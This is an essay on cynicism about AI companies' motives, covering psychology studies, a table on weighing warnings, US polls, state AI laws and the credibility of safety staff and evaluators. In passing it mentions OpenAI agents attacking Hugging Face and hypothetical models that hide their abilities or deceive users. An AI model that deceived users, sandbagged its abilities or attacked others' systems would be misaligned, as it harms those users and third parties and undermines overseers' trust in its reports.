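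These studies compare guesses with what people say they would do, and people flatter themselves. Only about 3 percent of people actually give blood. A reader of the Experimental History essay objected that the cynical guess, that 32 percent would donate for free, was probably closer to the truth than the students' account of themselves. The objection is fair for unpaid donation, but it offers less support for the belief that $15 makes a large difference. A review of studies that paid donors found no conclusive effect, though the studies were not very good.

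In *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, Heath (1999) gave 74 business students in Chicago a list of eight things people might want from a job. Four were external rewards (pay, benefits, security and a manager's praise). The others were learning, developing skills, accomplishing something worthwhile and feeling good about oneself. The students ranked the list for themselves, then predicted how their classmates and two groups of Citibank employees would rank it.

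Only 22 percent of the students put an external reward first for themselves, but 32 percent predicted that their classmates would, 54 percent that the bank's managers would, and 85 percent that its customer service staff would. On average the students expected pay to come first for both groups at the bank, but both groups ranked it seventh out of eight. Heath promised $10 to anyone whose predictions were accurate enough. Twelve percent won it, and 62 percent would have won if they had assumed that everyone wanted what they wanted themselves.

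The bank's employees may have been embarrassed to put pay first, so their rankings could understate how much it mattered. They also had nothing like the shares that an AI researcher owns. Still, the students were much more cynical about strangers than about their classmates, and most people who comment on the motives of AI companies' staff don't know them. Even people entering the same profession can be cynical about each other. In a survey of 486 prospective law students that Heath cites, 64 percent said they were drawn to law by intellectual appeal or a long-standing interest. Only 12 percent thought the same was true of their peers, and 62 percent thought their peers wanted the money.

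Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, tested whether people also expect too much bias from others. Married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players divided responsibility for good and bad things they had done jointly, and estimated how others would divide it. Suppose a husband is responsible for half of a couple's good decisions and half of its quarrels. A cynical wife would expect him to claim 60 percent of the good decisions and 40 percent of the quarrels. According to Ylikoski, people did expect this pattern, but the actual claims were closer to 60 percent of both. People probably overestimated their own part because they noticed and remembered it better, which is a mistake but not a selfish one. A safety researcher might similarly overestimate a danger because she thinks about it all day, and her opinion would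 then need correcting even if she gained nothing by it.

People tend to think they are less biased than others. Benforado and Hanson's *Naïve Cynicism* (2008) applies this to policy debates, where each side can believe that it sees the facts and that self-interest biases its opponents' views.

George Newman and Daylian Cain found that people judge an act with both charitable and commercial motives more harshly than a purely commercial one, and *Tainted altruism* confirmed the result in a preregistered replication with 501 Americans. If this applies to AI, people could judge a company that says it exists to benefit humanity and also sells shares more harshly than one that just sells chips. That might be why people accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy more often than they accuse Nvidia of greed, although Anthropic has also made more promises that people can compare with its conduct.

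### When to discount a source

People are right to give less weight to a claim that benefits the person making it, even if they are too cynical on average. How much less weight it deserves depends on what that person would have said if the claim were false.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people who know an AI model well, 40 report what they believe and 60 say whatever benefits them. The honest 40 always recognise a dangerous model, but they mistake a safe one for dangerous 10 percent of the time. A reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous, then hears from one of the 100, chosen at random.

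If people are paid for warnings, all 100 would warn about a dangerous model, and 64 would warn about a safe one (the 60 motivated by money and four honest people who are mistaken). If people lose something by warning, only the 40 honest people would warn about a dangerous model, and four of them would warn about a safe one.

| | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
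|---|---|---|
| Warnings pay | 28% | 0% |
| Warnings are costly | 71% | 14% |

A warning or a reassurance is far better evidence when the speaker stands to lose by giving it than when they stand to gain. Someone who would profit from alarm and still says the model is safe ought to be believed, whereas a reassurance from Nvidia's Huang should barely change the reader's mind.

The reader's opinion of human nature matters much less than whether she thinks warnings are profitable or costly to the people who give them, which is what people dispute about AI. If she thinks that 85 of the 100 follow the money, not 60, a profitable warning would put her estimate at 22 percent instead of 28. A costly warning would still put it at 71 percent, because selfish people don't give costly warnings, however many of them there are. If she keeps the figure at 60 but thinks a warning is equally likely to be profitable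 or costly, it should put her estimate at about 34 percent.

A personal sacrifice is evidence that the speaker is sincere, but not that she is right. If honest people mistook half of all safe models for dangerous ones, a warning backed by such a sacrifice would raise the reader's probability that a model is dangerous to only 33 percent. Kokotajlo risked most of his savings to be free to criticise OpenAI, which is a good reason to believe he means what he says. To judge whether his estimate of the danger is too high, one would have to look at his arguments and his forecasting record.

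Discounting a claim because of the speaker's motives also makes sense only when the listener has to take the claim on trust. Once outsiders have run a test that a company published, the company's motives for publishing it hardly matter. Those motives can still affect which tests the company publishes.

### Polls on AI companies and their leaders

Americans mostly distrust AI companies, and most also worry about AI. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by telephone. Only 5 percent thought that organisations representing their interests were driving AI development, while 47 percent disagreed, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Fifty-five percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025.

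CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May survey in which 2,064 adults were given a list of possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said the companies want to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities chose advancing science and medicine and making tasks easier. Many people must therefore have credited the companies with useful aims as well as selfish ones, which is a more moderate view than assuming they act mainly for their own gain.

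Trust in individual AI executives varies widely. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) draws on a poll of 1,566 registered voters taken in early May. Voters were more likely to view Dario Amodei negatively than positively, by 33 points. The gap was 51 points for Sam Altman, 66 for Mark Zuckerberg and 3 for Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59 percent chose none or were unsure. Google came first among the companies, with 10 percent.

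Veleonis advises companies on public opinion, so it gains if executives believe they have a trust problem. But it published its sample and method, and the independent polls broadly agree with its results. The ratings don't fit the idea that professing a mission makes people more hostile, since Zuckerberg, who professes one less often than Amodei, got the worst ratings. But voters have known Zuckerberg for two decades as the head of a social network, and many have probably never heard Amodei speak.

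Most Americans take the danger seriously despite this distrust. In September, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so at least 59 percent must have given both answers (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, as reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In a September survey of 2,051 adults, people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. They wanted companies and government to share the job and preferred slowing development to stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

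They don't trust the government much more. Two-thirds of respondents to the May survey for CBS News thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure AI is used appropriately. Among Veleonis's voters, 58 percent wanted more federal regulation of AI and 83 percent distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly, so at least 41 percent held both views. They may have in mind regulation by the states or an independent body, or they may think a badly written law is better than none.

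These polls can't show whether people discount a warning because it comes from an AI company. No published experiment seems to have varied only the source of an AI warning. (Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of headlines to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.) A good design would attribute the same warning to Amodei, to an academic with no ties to the industry, or to an employee who had just resigned, and would include a group that read no warning. If people who read Amodei's version rated the danger lower than those who read nothing, they would be mistakenly treating his self-interest as evidence of safety.

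### Promises and laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence depends on the goodwill of the companies that signed it. Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that they agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that cares only about profit will therefore comply only while compliance costs little or breaking its word would embarrass it.

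California, New York and Illinois have laws that bind AI developers whether or not they are willing to comply. California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow their own framework. The law makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives a selfish company a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

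New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature passed it with fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeated violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated those down to $1 million and $3 million before signing it.

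In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning more than $1 million every eight minutes. A developer that cared only about money would willingly pay a fine of that size if hiding an incident let it release a model a day earlier, unless the state could count many separate violations. The fines are tiny compared with the EU's, which can reach 3 percent of turnover. Both states compel companies to disclose information, but they rely heavily on the effects of disclosure, such as bad publicity, private lawsuits and worried employees. Their laws would therefore work less well against a company full of people who cared only about their own interests than a legislator planning for the worst case would like.

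Illinois has gone further by making outside audits compulsory. Unlike a disclosure law, an audit doesn't depend on the developer describing its own conduct honestly, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. The accord also mentions an outside auditor and could produce similar reports in a good year, but a developer that had signed only the accord could cancel the audit in a bad year without breaking any law.

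### Where distrust led

Politicians have used distrust of AI companies to argue both for and against rules. California is the clearest case of distrust leading to stronger checks. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended trusting companies but verifying what they say. It cited tobacco and oil companies that had kept quiet about their own research into the harm they caused, and argued for transparency, outside assessment and whistleblower protection. Senate Bill 53 followed a few months later.

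Even there, distrust was only part of the argument. According to the law's opening findings, the big developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. That would justify a common standard even if every developer meant well. The law was also weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed, because it did not require audits. He said he vetoed that bill because it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. Those reasons had little to do with anyone's motives.

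In Congress, distrust of big technology companies helped protect the states' power to act. When the Senate considered the proposal to stop states from regulating AI, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it, saying it could let these companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives. The Senate removed the proposal in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Other senators had different reasons for opposing it, including the traditional powers of the states.

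In the White House, David Sacks distrusted a company that asked for regulation, accusing Anthropic of scaring people into rules that suited it. Blackburn, by contrast, distrusted companies that wanted to escape regulation. They disagreed about which policy selfish companies wanted, but not necessarily about how selfish the companies were.

It is harder to tell how much Sacks's suspicion influenced federal policy. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that Trump has called fears about AI a hoax and that, on the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. But he and his advisers also wanted to stay ahead of China and to spare start-ups from different rules in every state. They might have resisted regulation just as firmly if they had trusted Amodei's motives. Congress also fails to pass laws on many subjects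 where nobody questions the motives of those giving warnings. Sacks, an influential official, did use a company's supposed motives to dismiss its warnings, but his remarks don't establish that the United States would otherwise have had a federal AI law.

Accidents may have done more to produce demands for oversight than opinions about motives have. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, and California's attorney general later sued. The IPS Journal opinion article *Tech's own goal* argues that distrust itself tends to create demand for stricter regulation. Its examples include banks after the 2008 financial crisis and German nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. In both cases a catastrophe came first, so it is unclear how much of the demand came from distrust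 and how much from the catastrophe itself.

The article's comparison with vaccines is more useful. Many vaccine sceptics believe that drug companies put profit before safety and that the industry has captured its regulators. They therefore reject true reassurances and become more afraid of vaccines. Suspicion of Anthropic could instead make people less afraid of its product, because Anthropic says the product may be dangerous. In either case, someone who only asks who profits will reject what the company says, even though it may be true.

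### The standing of safety staff

Some people discount what AI companies' safety staff say. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, commentators suggested that he was helping to sell its shares, although he said he owned none. No study seems to have measured how common that reaction is, and legislators have still been willing to hear from such people. In October 2026 the New York City Council heard from people at the AI companies and from employees who had recently left, as KSAT reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*.

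California's Senate Bill 53 suggests that distrust of a company can even raise the standing of its safety staff, because legislators who expect a developer to hide bad news need someone inside to reveal it. The law's main whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of a serious safety incident. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and may not punish them for telling the authorities about a catastrophic risk. An engineer in another department who notices the same danger has less protection.

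The law offers these employees protection and legal fees but no reward. A legislator who assumed that everyone works for money might add a bounty, and more people would probably come forward. Each report would then be weaker evidence, because a warning that earns the employee a large payment resembles the profitable warnings in the table above. That would matter little for reports that investigators could check against the company's records, but more for judgements that nobody can easily verify, such as a researcher's opinion that a model is hiding its abilities. Heath's results are another reason to ask staff what stops them from speaking before deciding that they need a reward.

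A researcher can also lose credibility by having no financial stake. Ratner and Miller found in 2001 that people hesitate to act on public issues that don't affect them, because they feel it is not their place. Ylikoski points out a similar rule in American courts, where a person must usually have suffered some injury before asking a judge to review a decision. Critics may therefore tell an academic who owns no shares in an AI company that AI is none of his business, while accusing a safety researcher who does own shares of promoting her company. This is a guess about how the finding would apply to AI, and many academics have spoken about AI risk without apparent difficulty.

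Suspicion might also put people off safety jobs. Someone who would accept lower pay for work she admires has less reason to do so if her friends think the work is public relations. The tainted altruism results suggest people might respect her more if she took an ordinary engineering job at the same company and admitted she wanted the money. But there seem to be no data on how many people have turned down safety jobs for this reason, rather than out of fear of the technology, a fear Gao described.

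Suspicion could affect what companies offer the people who do apply. Heath worried mainly that managers who misjudge what their staff want will offer them the wrong deal. An AI company that thinks researchers come for the money might give them more shares when they would rather have more computing power or the authority to delay a release. The shares would increase the conflict of interest that made outsiders suspicious.

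Outside evaluators can help by checking claims that people would otherwise have to take on trust. If a safety researcher says that a model deceives its users and METR's embedded team finds the same thing, a reader no longer has to decide whether the researcher was protecting the value of her shares. Evaluators can also make a reassuring result more credible, which outsiders would otherwise have the most reason to doubt. Support for independent standards in Quinnipiac's September poll suggests that the public likes the idea, though people can want independent checks and still disbelieve the people who carry them out.

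Critics can also suspect the evaluators, as Sacks and others did when they questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and most of them have worked at a developer, hope to, or have friends who do. Rejecting everyone with such a connection would leave few evaluators. Publishing the tests so that hostile experts can repeat them would answer more of the critics' doubts than another statement that the evaluators are independent. Some tests can't be published because they involve trade secrets or instructions for making weapons, and for those the public will still have to trust someone's account of the results.
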